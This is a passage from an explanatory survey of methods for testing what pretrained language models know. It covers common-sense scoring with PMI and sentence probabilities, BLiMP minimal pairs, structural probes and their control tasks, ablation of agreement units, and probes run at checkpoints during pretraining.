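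They could then have used the probability of the object as the score, but common words are fairly probable almost anywhere. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead, which measures how much more probable the object $t$ becomes once the model can see the subject $h$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,h\mid r)=\log p(t\mid h,r)-\log p(t\mid r)$$

Here $r$ is the relation expressed by the rest of the sentence. BERT-large estimates $p(t\mid h,r)$ from the sentence with only the object masked, and $p(t\mid r)$ from the sentence with both subject and object masked.

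Suppose, with invented numbers, that BERT gives these probabilities for the end of "You are likely to find a ferret in the ___":

| Object | Probability with "ferret" visible | Probability with "ferret" masked | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet store | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 3.40 |
| office | 0.030 | 0.040 | −0.29 |

"Office" has the higher plain probability because text often mentions offices. But seeing "ferret" makes "pet store" 30 times more probable ($\ln 30 \approx 3.40$) and "office" slightly less probable, so "pet store" has the higher PMI. For a two-word object, BERT first fills in the word to which it gives the higher probability, then the other, and the two probabilities are multiplied. For example, 0.06 for "store" and then 0.2 for "pet" would give the 0.012 in the table.

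The full method also multiplies the first term by a weight $\lambda$, which adjusts how much plain probability counts. It then averages the result with the same calculation run from object to subject. With $\lambda = 1.55$, the value Feldman and colleagues used in their main test, the scores in the example become 0.97 and −2.22 before averaging.

The main test had 2,400 triples, half taken from ConceptNet and half made by replacing one element of a ConceptNet triple with a random one. The method reached an F1 score of 78.8. (F1 combines precision, the share of accepted triples that are true, with recall, the share of true triples that the method accepts.) Three systems trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples scored between 79.4 and 89.2, but earlier work had found that many of the test triples were reworded training triples, which inflates these systems' scores.

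Feldman and colleagues then ran the method on 3,000 candidate triples from Wikipedia, and two people rated the 100 best-scoring ones from 0 ("doesn't make sense") to 4 ("generally true"). The average rating was 3.00, against 2.50 to 2.61 for the trained systems. This supports their claim that the pretrained model generalises better, though they chose $\lambda$ using the same kind of ratings. A version that just strung the words together, as in "ferret at location pet store", averaged 2.95, so writing the sentences more carefully made little difference here.

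PMI measures association. Replacing one element of a true triple with a random one usually produces a triple whose parts are unrelated, so a model can reject it without knowing the fact being tested. A harder test would use false triples whose parts often occur together.

### Comparing sentences that differ by a word

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, used pairs or small sets of sentences that are mostly the same, of which only one makes sense. The model scores each sentence $S$ of $n$ words, and the highest score counts as its answer:

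$$\mathrm{Score}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(w_k\mid \mathrm{context}_k)$$

For a next-word predictor, the context is the words before $w_k$. For a model like BERT, it is all the other words in the sentence. Dividing by $n$ keeps a sentence from scoring worse just because it is long.

RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT that Facebook trained on far more text, had the best average score and led on six of the seven tasks. Some of its scores, in percent, were:

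| Task | Example | Chance | RoBERTa-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible or senseless statement | Money can be used for buying cars / stars | 50.0 | 79.2 | 99.1 |
| Who the pronoun refers to | Paul tried to call George, but Paul / George wasn't successful | 50.0 | 69.3 | 92.0 |
| Why a statement is senseless | An elephant won't go in the fridge because it is bigger / is usually gray / can't eat a fridge | 33.3 | 51.2 | 97.5 |
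| What happens next (HellaSwag) | Four endings to a described scene | 25.0 | 50.0 | 94.5 |

These scores are old, and another experiment in the paper matters more for the method. Zhou and colleagues edited test items so that the right answer should change. A model that prefers "People usually like wealth" to "People hardly like wealth" should reverse its preference when "like" becomes "hate". They counted a pair as consistent if the model got both versions right or both wrong, so guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa-large scored 44% when they replaced a word, 33% when they deleted one and 29% when they added one. Most of the other models did worse.

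Scores this far below chance mean that the models tended to make the same choice regardless of the change, as would happen if "usually" fits better than "hardly" in most sentences. The test has only 75 items per type of change, and some came from a task on which the models were already near chance. Still, the result agrees with the finding that inserting "not" into a LAMA sentence often left BERT's answer unchanged.

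### Knowledge of the world or statistics of wording

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how far a model can get on wording alone. They ran four multiple-choice tests on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, and then ran them again with the question removed, so that the model scored only the candidate answers. If the answers gave nothing away, this should produce chance results. The scores, in percent, were:

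| Test | Chance | Answers only | Question and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA (how to do a household task) | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Social IQa (people's feelings and motives) | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| WinoGrande (who or what a phrase refers to) | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

On PIQA, Gopher got 23 of its 30 points above chance from the answers alone, without seeing the task. Answer-only scores also rose with model size. On HellaSwag, they went from 25.8% for a model with 44 million weights to 57.0% for Gopher. Part of the apparent gain in common sense was therefore a better ability to spot the right answer without the question. Other evaluation details that have little to do with common sense, such as the prompt format and the scoring formula, changed results by up to 19%.

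Hoffmann and colleagues recommend looking at the difference between a model's score with the question and its score with the answers alone. This difference may leave out some common sense, because some wrong answers are implausible by themselves. For example, one wrong answer to a PIQA question about making an outdoor pillow is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. A model that rejects this answer without seeing the question may be relying on wording cues or on knowledge of tin cans.

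The same problem affects every test that uses a sentence's probability as the score. A language model estimates how likely someone is to write a sentence. True and sensible statements are often more likely than senseless ones, so knowledge of the world and familiarity with how people usually describe it tend to give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when people rarely write the sensible statement. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), this reporting bias makes it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A high score on ordinary pairs can't distinguish knowledge from familiarity, but a test can do so by using sensible statements that people rarely write or, as Zhou and colleagues did, by changing a word that flips the answer.

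The human judgements are also open to some doubt, since putting an elephant in the fridge makes sense if the elephant is a toy. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), people rated odd sentences as more sensible than two language models did, possibly because people imagined contexts in which the sentences would be reasonable. The models could write such contexts when prompted, but seemed not to take them into account when rating a sentence by itself.

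### Does further training reveal common sense or add it?

A little extra training might draw out more of a model's common-sense knowledge than filling in blanks or scoring sentences does. In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) trained the largest version of T5 to complete triples from ATOMIC 2020, a collection of 1.33 million common-sense triples with 23 relations, using only three examples per relation, or 69 in all. After this training, the model completed the location of a nail with "in wall", for example. Human judges accepted 75.7% of the triples it produced, compared with 86.4% after training on the full collection.

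Da and colleagues concluded that the extra training mostly teaches the model an "interface" to what it had already learned in pretraining. This is convincing because 69 examples can't contain much about the world, and none of the subjects in the test appeared in the training triples. A result for GPT-3 also supports it. Judges accepted 39.9% of GPT-3's triples when its prompt contained no examples and 71.7% when it contained three for the relation in question. GPT-3's weights were the same in both cases, so the examples can only have shown it what kind of answer to give.

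Their other evidence is weaker. They compared T5's weights before and after training and found that the attention parts changed most, while the feed-forward parts, where many researchers think facts are stored, changed little. This evidence is only as strong as the hypothesis that facts are stored there, and small changes to weights can have large effects.

The experiment doesn't show whether the gap between 75.7% and 86.4% comes from new knowledge or a better grasp of the format. GPT-2 XL is harder to interpret. It rose from 40.1% with three examples per relation to 72.5% with the full collection. It may have stored less in pretraining, or it may have needed more examples to express what it had stored. The judges' standard was fairly generous, because "sometimes/likely true" was enough. They accepted "PersonX will be sick" as an effect of a skunk's spray.

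### ChatGPT in 2023

Bian, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, reported what became a common view of common sense in chatbots, though their results are now dated because they tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They gave it questions from 11 common-sense datasets, using 100 from nearly every one. It scored 94% on easy science questions, but 62% on questions about social situations, where people had scored 86.9%, and 52% on questions about time, where people had scored 75.8%.

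Bian and colleagues then took 20 questions from each dataset and asked ChatGPT what knowledge was needed to answer them. For the outdoor pillow question, where the right answer is to blow into a trash bag, it listed five items, including how to tie a rubber band. Human annotators judged two of the five useful and added two that were missing: that a tin can is hard and a trash bag soft, and that people prefer soft pillows. That gives a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 44.4%. Average F1 scores ranged from 46.8% on the time questions to 76.1% on one of the science datasets. Yet when they prompted ChatGPT for specific common-sense knowledge, most of what it wrote was accurate. They concluded that it had the knowledge but couldn't identify which knowledge a question required.

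However, listing the knowledge a question needs is a different skill from using it. Many people would choose the trash bag at once but explain their choice poorly. The lists were usually better for questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly (87.9% against 42.8% on one dataset), which suggests some connection between the two skills. But there was no difference on a dataset about numbers, and each comparison involves only about ten questions.

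### Results from 2026

Newer models do well on most of the older tests, so researchers now write questions designed to make them fail. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 of these questions in 20 categories. One asks whether a person whose internet has stopped working should look up a fix on Google or phone the provider. Among eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on, answered 80.3% correctly, and the older GPT-4o got 39.7%. Consistency, the share of questions that a model got right on every run, was 74.0% for the best model and on average about ten points below accuracy. Thinking added only about three points overall and lowered scores in some categories. Questions with an unstated physical constraint were among the hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%.

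Tang attributes the failures to models following familiar patterns despite having the relevant knowledge. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test that knowledge separately. It also had no formal human baseline, which matters because some of the questions are less clear-cut than they look. In one, for example, a person with mobile data could look up the troubleshooting steps online. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers per model implies three.

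SimpleBench is a set of over 200 multiple-choice trick questions. Its human baseline, 83.7%, is the average of only nine people. Its makers used to claim on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that claim out.

By November 2026, the best models scored close to 100% even on questions that researchers had selected because models got them wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, in 136 families of four closely related versions. At least one model got each prompt wrong during development. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model got all four versions right four times each. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all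 16 answers right for 85% of families. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every try, so random slips explain only part of it.

Kelly and colleagues' results have little to do with training memory. Only 16 of their 544 prompts are in the category for common sense and physical reasoning. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, and errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed.

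## Syntax: sentence pairs and classifiers trained on activations

Sentence scoring suits grammar better than common sense, because it is easier to write two sentences that differ only in the point under test. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" describe the same thing in nearly the same words, so if a model consistently gives the correct version more probability, knowledge about cats can't explain the preference.

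### Minimal pairs

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it in from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are equally odd. A model gets a pair right if it gives the whole acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. Twenty people also judged which sentence was acceptable in a sample of pairs from every set.

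The table gives percentage scores for six of the areas. The 5-gram model estimates each word's probability from counts of sequences of up to five words.

| Area | Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
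| Which objects a verb can take | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Words like "ever" and "any" | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands (phrases that a question word can't leave) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
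| All 67 sets | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model did badly, so counts of neighbouring words aren't enough to pass most of the test. GPT-2 was close to people on agreement and well behind them on islands and quantifiers. Warstadt and colleagues thought the amount of training text mattered most, because GPT-2 was trained on about a hundred times as much text as two other neural models of different designs, which both scored just under 70%. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current models have been trained on far more text, so we can infer little about them from its scores.

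A model can make the right choice for a shallow reason. It might rank "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous". Warstadt and colleagues checked for this on parts of the test by comparing only the probability of the critical word, given the words before it. The overall results were much the same.

Warstadt and colleagues also gave a cautionary example. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is acceptable because "what" is the object of "find", while "Brett knew that many waiters find" is incomplete. The models tended to fail on pairs like this one, but they mostly succeeded when the unacceptable sentence had both "what" and an unneeded object. A model that simply assigned "that" a higher probability than "what" would produce the same results. They therefore recommend looking at several related sets of pairs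 before concluding that a model has learned a rule.

Agreement was also harder when another noun came between the subject and its verb. GPT-2 scored 22 points lower on sentences like "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", where the subject is plural and the noun in between is singular, than on sentences like "The sisters bake".

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. If so, a set of 1,000 pairs is closer to one construction tested repeatedly with different words than to 1,000 separate tests.

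Researchers have since built similar tests in other languages. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) lists collections for Chinese (38 sets), Japanese (39) and Russian (45), and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes one for German with 82,711 items. MultiBLiMP (2025) covers the most languages, with subject-verb pairs for 90. These tests cover grammar that English barely has. Russian adjectives agree with their nouns in number, gender and case, and Chinese puts a classifier that suits the noun's animacy or shape between a number and a noun.

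### The structural probe

Minimal pairs show which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, but not whether it works out their structure. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looked for that structure in the activations.

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which every word except one attaches to another word. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the exception is the main word, "moves". "Mouse" attaches to "moves" as its subject, and "cat" attaches to "mouse" because it helps identify which mouse. The first "the" attaches to "mouse", while "by" and the second "the" attach to "cat". "Mouse" is therefore one link from "moves" and "cat" is two, even though "cat" is next to "moves" in the sentence and "mouse" is four words away.

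Hewitt and Manning asked whether distances between activations match distances in the tree. An activation holds much besides syntax, so they allowed themselves one transformation. They multiply every activation by the same matrix $B$ and then take the squared length of the difference between two words:

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2=\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ are the activations of words $i$ and $j$ at some layer. Training adjusts $B$ so that this number comes as close as possible to the number of steps $d_T(w_i,w_j)$ between the two words, over all pairs of words in many sentences that people have parsed by hand:

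$$\min_B \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(w_i^\ell,w_j^\ell)-\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i^\ell-\mathbf{h}_j^\ell)\rVert^2\,\right|$$

The sum runs over sentences $\ell$, and dividing by the squared sentence length $|s_\ell|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the third was the word's position in the sentence: (0, 0, 2) for "mouse", (0, 1, 5) for "cat" and (1, 0, 6) for "moves". Let $B$ keep only the first two numbers.

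| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance, raw activations | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse, moves | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| mouse, cat | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| cat, moves | 2 | 3 | 2 |

To rebuild the tree, the method finds the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance (a minimum spanning tree). It can do this by linking the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. After applying $B$, this correctly links "mouse" to "moves" and "mouse" to "cat". With the raw activations, it would start by linking "cat" to "moves".

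Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. A possible reason is geometric. In the example sentence, "mouse" has three neighbours in the tree: "the", "cat" and "moves". Each should be at distance 1 from "mouse" and 2 from the other two. This is impossible with ordinary distances, since two points at distance 1 from "mouse" can be 2 apart only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and a third point can't be opposite both. If the distances are squared, the points fit when each link is at right angles to the others, because the squared distance between any two of the neighbours is then $1^2+1^2=2$ by Pythagoras' theorem.

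The resulting tree has no arrows, so it doesn't show which word in each linked pair attaches to the other. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained another matrix so that the squared length of each transformed activation matches the word's depth, the number of steps from the main word. For BERT-large, this identified the main word in 90% of sentences.

They scored the trees by the share of links that were right, using newspaper sentences:

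| What the probe read | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors before they take in any context | 26.8 |
| The same vectors after an untrained network | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

(ELMo is a 2018 model with an older design than the transformer.) BERT-large's activations have 1,024 numbers, but letting the matrix $B$ keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results further, so the syntactic information seems to occupy a small part of the space.

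### What the classifier may have learned by itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so some of the skill may come from the probe instead of the language model. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and "cat" is nearly always a noun. A probe that can identify the word from its activation could memorise a label for each word and score well without using any grammatical information from the model.

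Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same type of classifier to predict these labels. No property of English connects the words to the labels, so only memorising can work. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task the classifier's selectivity. For the task of finding which word each word attaches to, the random rule was to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. They used ELMo's first layer:

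| Task | Type of classifier | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Attachment | Bilinear (one matrix comparing two words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Attachment | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

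The larger network learned arbitrary attachments slightly better than real ones. Its 92.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes syntax, although it doesn't show that ELMo lacks it. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear classifier labeled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have its small lead because it makes each word easier to identify.

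This objection is fairly weak against the structural probe. If the probe could build trees from word identity alone, it should have done so with ELMo's context-free word vectors, but from those it recovered only 26.8% of the links, far fewer than linking each word to its neighbour does.

The probe could also be using meaning. In a sentence about a chef, a restaurant and a meal, a classifier could guess much of the tree from which words usually go together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in ordinary test sentences with made-up ones of the same grammatical form, which leaves the tree unchanged. For example, "The mouse by the cat moves" might become "The blick by the dax nerps". Using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, they trained the structural probe and a variant that learns directly to predict the tree's links on normal sentences, then tested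 both on the nonsense sentences. The variant's score fell by 15.4 points on average.

With the variant, BERT still led the best simple baseline by 20.4 points. They scored the structural probe by how well it ranked the distances between words. On that measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

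So the probes do use meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax, since the fault may lie in the probes, which never saw nonsense in training. The made-up words are also new to the language models, which have to break them into unfamiliar fragments, and that could make the activations less clear for reasons unrelated to grammar. Their other criticism, that a good score on the simplified trees is a modest achievement, is harder to answer. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without arrows or labels, compared with over a billion once each link has a direction and one of 36 types. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) partly addresses this with the Polar Probe, which adds the direction and type of each link.

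Even a network with random weights mixes information from nearby words into its activations. Since nearby words are often linked, a probe can recover some syntax from a network that has learned nothing. Hewitt and Manning included the untrained network for this reason, and its score of 59.8% is surprisingly high. ELMo scored 77.0%, and only the 17-point difference is clearly the result of pretraining the layers that read context. The baseline still includes some pretraining, because its input vectors came from ELMo. Hewitt and Manning report no matching baseline for BERT-large, so part of its lead over the untrained network could come from its different design.

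### Where the structural probe goes wrong

Most probing studies report one average over many sentences, which can hide how many of the links are easy ones between neighbouring words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked at which links the probes get wrong. They trained the structural probe and the Polar Probe on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from UD-EWT, a collection of hand-parsed English web text. They tested the probes on other UD-EWT sentences and on 80,000 sentences they generated to vary one property at a time.

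Some of the generated sentences put adverbs between subject and verb ("The mouse quickly and silently moves"). Others put a phrase with another noun there, or nested clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". People also find such nested clauses hard.

Accuracy fell as the two linked words got further apart and as the link sat deeper in the tree. When adverbs separated the words, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, the probes did much better than a baseline that measures distances between the raw activations, without $B$, but they did no better than it on the deepest links in the web sentences. This comparison shows what the trained matrix adds, not what pretraining adds.

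Word predictability made little difference to probe performance. This is encouraging because a probe that relied on familiar word combinations should do worse on surprising ones. The results on nonsense sentences seem to conflict somewhat with this, but those sentences use made-up words, which lack the meaning and usual part of speech that surprising words still have.

The Polar Probe produced wrong trees for most sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where a single phrase separates the subject from its verb. It tended to link the verb to both nouns. Errors were more common when the two nouns matched in number, so "The mouse by the cats moves" would be easier. Using BERT, which reads the context on both sides of a word, helped somewhat.

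The probe's errors don't show that the language models misanalyse these sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier work in which a matching noun made models more confident of the verb form when they predicted the next word. The "cat" that causes the probe's error would then make the model's prediction easier. The researchers suggest several reasons for the errors. Most links in the probe's training sentences join neighbouring words, which biases it towards linking neighbours. The models may encode syntax in a curved region of the space that no single matrix can straighten. Some of the errors may also come from the models themselves.

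This limit applies to probes in general. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of Hewitt and Manning's method, notes that a probe can show only whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract. If one probe fails, another may still succeed.

### Units that respond to agreement

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. One way to test this is to interfere with the model and see whether its grammar gets worse. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* with seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights, six of which had no post-training. A unit here is one number in the activation vector that a layer passes to the next. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they recorded every unit while a model processed the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences,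 and selected the 1% of units whose size differed most reliably between the two.

They first checked whether the choice of units depended on the particular sentences used. When they split a set in half and picked units separately from each half, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the set. When they randomly relabelled grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%.

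Next they set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on sentence pairs they hadn't used to select the units. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, against 1.7 points when they switched off a random 1% of units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points for Gemma and 12.7 for Mistral to only 0.8 for DeepSeek. These units therefore matter for choosing the grammatical sentence in some models, but in DeepSeek the method apparently missed the relevant units, or the ability is spread across too many units for 1% to matter much. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect from a much narrower change. Removing only the negative values of about 1% of neurons sharply lowered BLiMP accuracy in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3, and did less harm to most of their other abilities.

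Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units they had found for each set. No unit was selected for all 67 sets, so there was no sign of a general syntax unit. Most areas of grammar shared few units, but agreement was the exception. Sets within the same type of agreement shared 69% of their units for determiners and nouns ("that chair"), 40% for subjects and verbs, and 23% for pronouns such as "themselves". Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, and 6% to 8% with other areas of grammar.

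The models seem to have formed this category in training without anyone labelling it, but one of the paper's controls weakens the evidence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is only slightly below the overlap between different types of agreement, and it is higher than the overlap with other areas of grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to a change of word in general. The researchers also didn't switch off the shared units separately, so it is still unknown whether models depend on them for several types of agreement at once.

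They ran the same analysis on Gemma in Russian and Chinese, and agreement again gave some of the most coherent groups of units. English agreement units overlapped with Russian ones by 10% and with Chinese ones by 2%. They also compared subject-verb agreement units for every pair of the 90 languages in MultiBLiMP. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete descriptions in a database of grammatical features, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units. But related languages often share words and spelling too, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those from the effect of grammar.

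### Places and dates

The same design works for facts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of each name. For the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates of places left out of training, but only 36% when the places were schools, churches and other sites within New York City, most of them obscure. Probes also recovered when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out. Asking for the location in the prompt made little or no difference, so the information seems to be in the activations whether or not the prompt asks for it. Here too, the probe might be learning the task itself, since a model might encode only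 which country a place is in, and the probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time. Normally, an average of 7% of other places had predictions closer to a place's true location than that place's own prediction was. For places in left-out countries the figure was 16%, against 50% by chance. The probe put these countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates for places and the probe learns to convert them into latitude and longitude. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, avoid training a probe. They take a few early and a few late texts, subtract one group's vectors from the other's, and rank other texts along the resulting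 line, which put American presidents' State of the Union speeches in roughly the right order. But a speech contains many clues to its date, while a city's name gives no clue to its latitude, so Gurnee and Tegmark's result is better evidence of what the weights store.

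## The order of learning: tests repeated during pretraining

Probes can recover some syntax even from an untrained network, so a finished model's score can overstate what it learned in pretraining. Some researchers therefore save many copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and run the same tests on each. The first checkpoint has random weights, so its score is the baseline. If the probe's classifier learns part of the task by itself, it will do so at every checkpoint, so researchers can credit a gain between two checkpoints to the text the model read in between.

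When a model's score on factual questions rises during pretraining, its weights may encode more facts, the wording of the questions may cause fewer failures, or the model may guess better. Repeated tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

### ALBERT

Zhao and colleagues cite *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2020) for syntactic knowledge. Chiang and colleagues had about 1,000 checkpoints to store, so they chose ALBERT, whose checkpoints are small because it reuses the same weights at every layer. They trained it for a million updates (adjustments to the weights) on 16 GB of text from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, which took eight days and cost about $700.

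Researchers trained linear classifiers on ALBERT's activations at different points in pretraining, using four tasks. Two tested syntax (labelling parts of speech and phrases), and two tested meaning (finding which expressions refer to the same thing, and working out who did what to whom). Scores on all four rose steeply at the start. The syntactic scores stopped improving after about 100,000 updates, a tenth of the run, and the who-did-what score peaked at about 150,000 and then fell slightly. These results support the survey's claim that models encode syntax, but they give no reason to think that models learn syntax before sentence meaning.

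Chiang and colleagues tested ALBERT's factual knowledge every 50,000 updates, using LAMA's templates for seven T-REx relations, such as "native language". Scores generally rose, but some swung widely, and the final model didn't always do best. They inferred that ALBERT's knowledge depends on what it has read recently and that it tends to forget older material. That is plausible, but they used only one template per relation, so a score could also have dropped because the template stopped working for facts that were still in the weights.

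ALBERT also learned to fill in function words such as "the" and "of" first, then verbs, and finally nouns and names. Many factual blanks have names as answers, so a model could be slow to learn to fill them in partly because names are hard to predict in general.

### Five sets of tests on RoBERTa

*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covered more kinds of knowledge. The researchers repeated the pretraining of RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, on 46 billion tokens of text. Training ran for a million updates, or nearly three passes through the text. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 updates and more at the start, and ran five published sets of tests on each.

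To compare speeds, they recorded when each score reached 97% of the best value it had at any checkpoint:

| Knowledge | Tests | When scores reached 97% of their best |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Classifiers trained on activations | After 20% of the updates |
| Language | BLiMP's sentence pairs | After 36% |
| Facts | LAMA | Mostly after more than half |
| Common sense | LAMA's ConceptNet part; the sentence sets of Zhou and colleagues | Mostly after more than half |
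| Reasoning | Choosing a word, as in "A chicken ___ has horns" (never, rarely, sometimes, often, always) | Many tests showed no stable learning |

One pass through the text took 36% of the training updates, so RoBERTa learned most of the grammar in these tests from sentences it had not been trained on before.

The averages for facts and common sense combine tests with very different results. Scores on LAMA's SQuAD and ConceptNet questions improved slowly and steadily. Scores on T-REx levelled off quickly, and the model learned little of Google-RE. Scores on working out what a pronoun refers to fluctuated. Liu and colleagues think these differences explain why Chiang's team saw no general improvement in facts, since that team tested only part of T-REx.

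On the reasoning tests, RoBERTa did no better than guessing when it compared the sizes of objects, and it scored highest on the "always or never" questions before any training. These results are from a small model from 2021, and later models do far better at reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa separately on about 12 GB each of Wikipedia, news and stories. The model learned language first in every case, but how well it learned facts depended heavily on the text, and it learned them very slowly from stories. Stories were also the worst source for common sense, although researchers often use them to study it. Tripling the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 GB made little difference, even on questions about facts from Wikipedia. A 36 GB mixture of all three sources gave better results on every kind of test, so variety may matter more than quantity.

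### Varying the amount of text

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared finished models trained on different amounts of text. Twelve were versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, and the last was the published RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion.

Classifiers for syntax reached 90% of their possible gain after about 10 million words of pretraining. On BLiMP, agreement made nearly all its gains between 1 and 10 million words, while islands and other constructions with question words needed up to 100 million. With 100 million words, the overall BLiMP score was within 9 points of people's. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a human learner takes in roughly 10 to 100 million words, so the models did not need vastly more language than people do to learn grammar.

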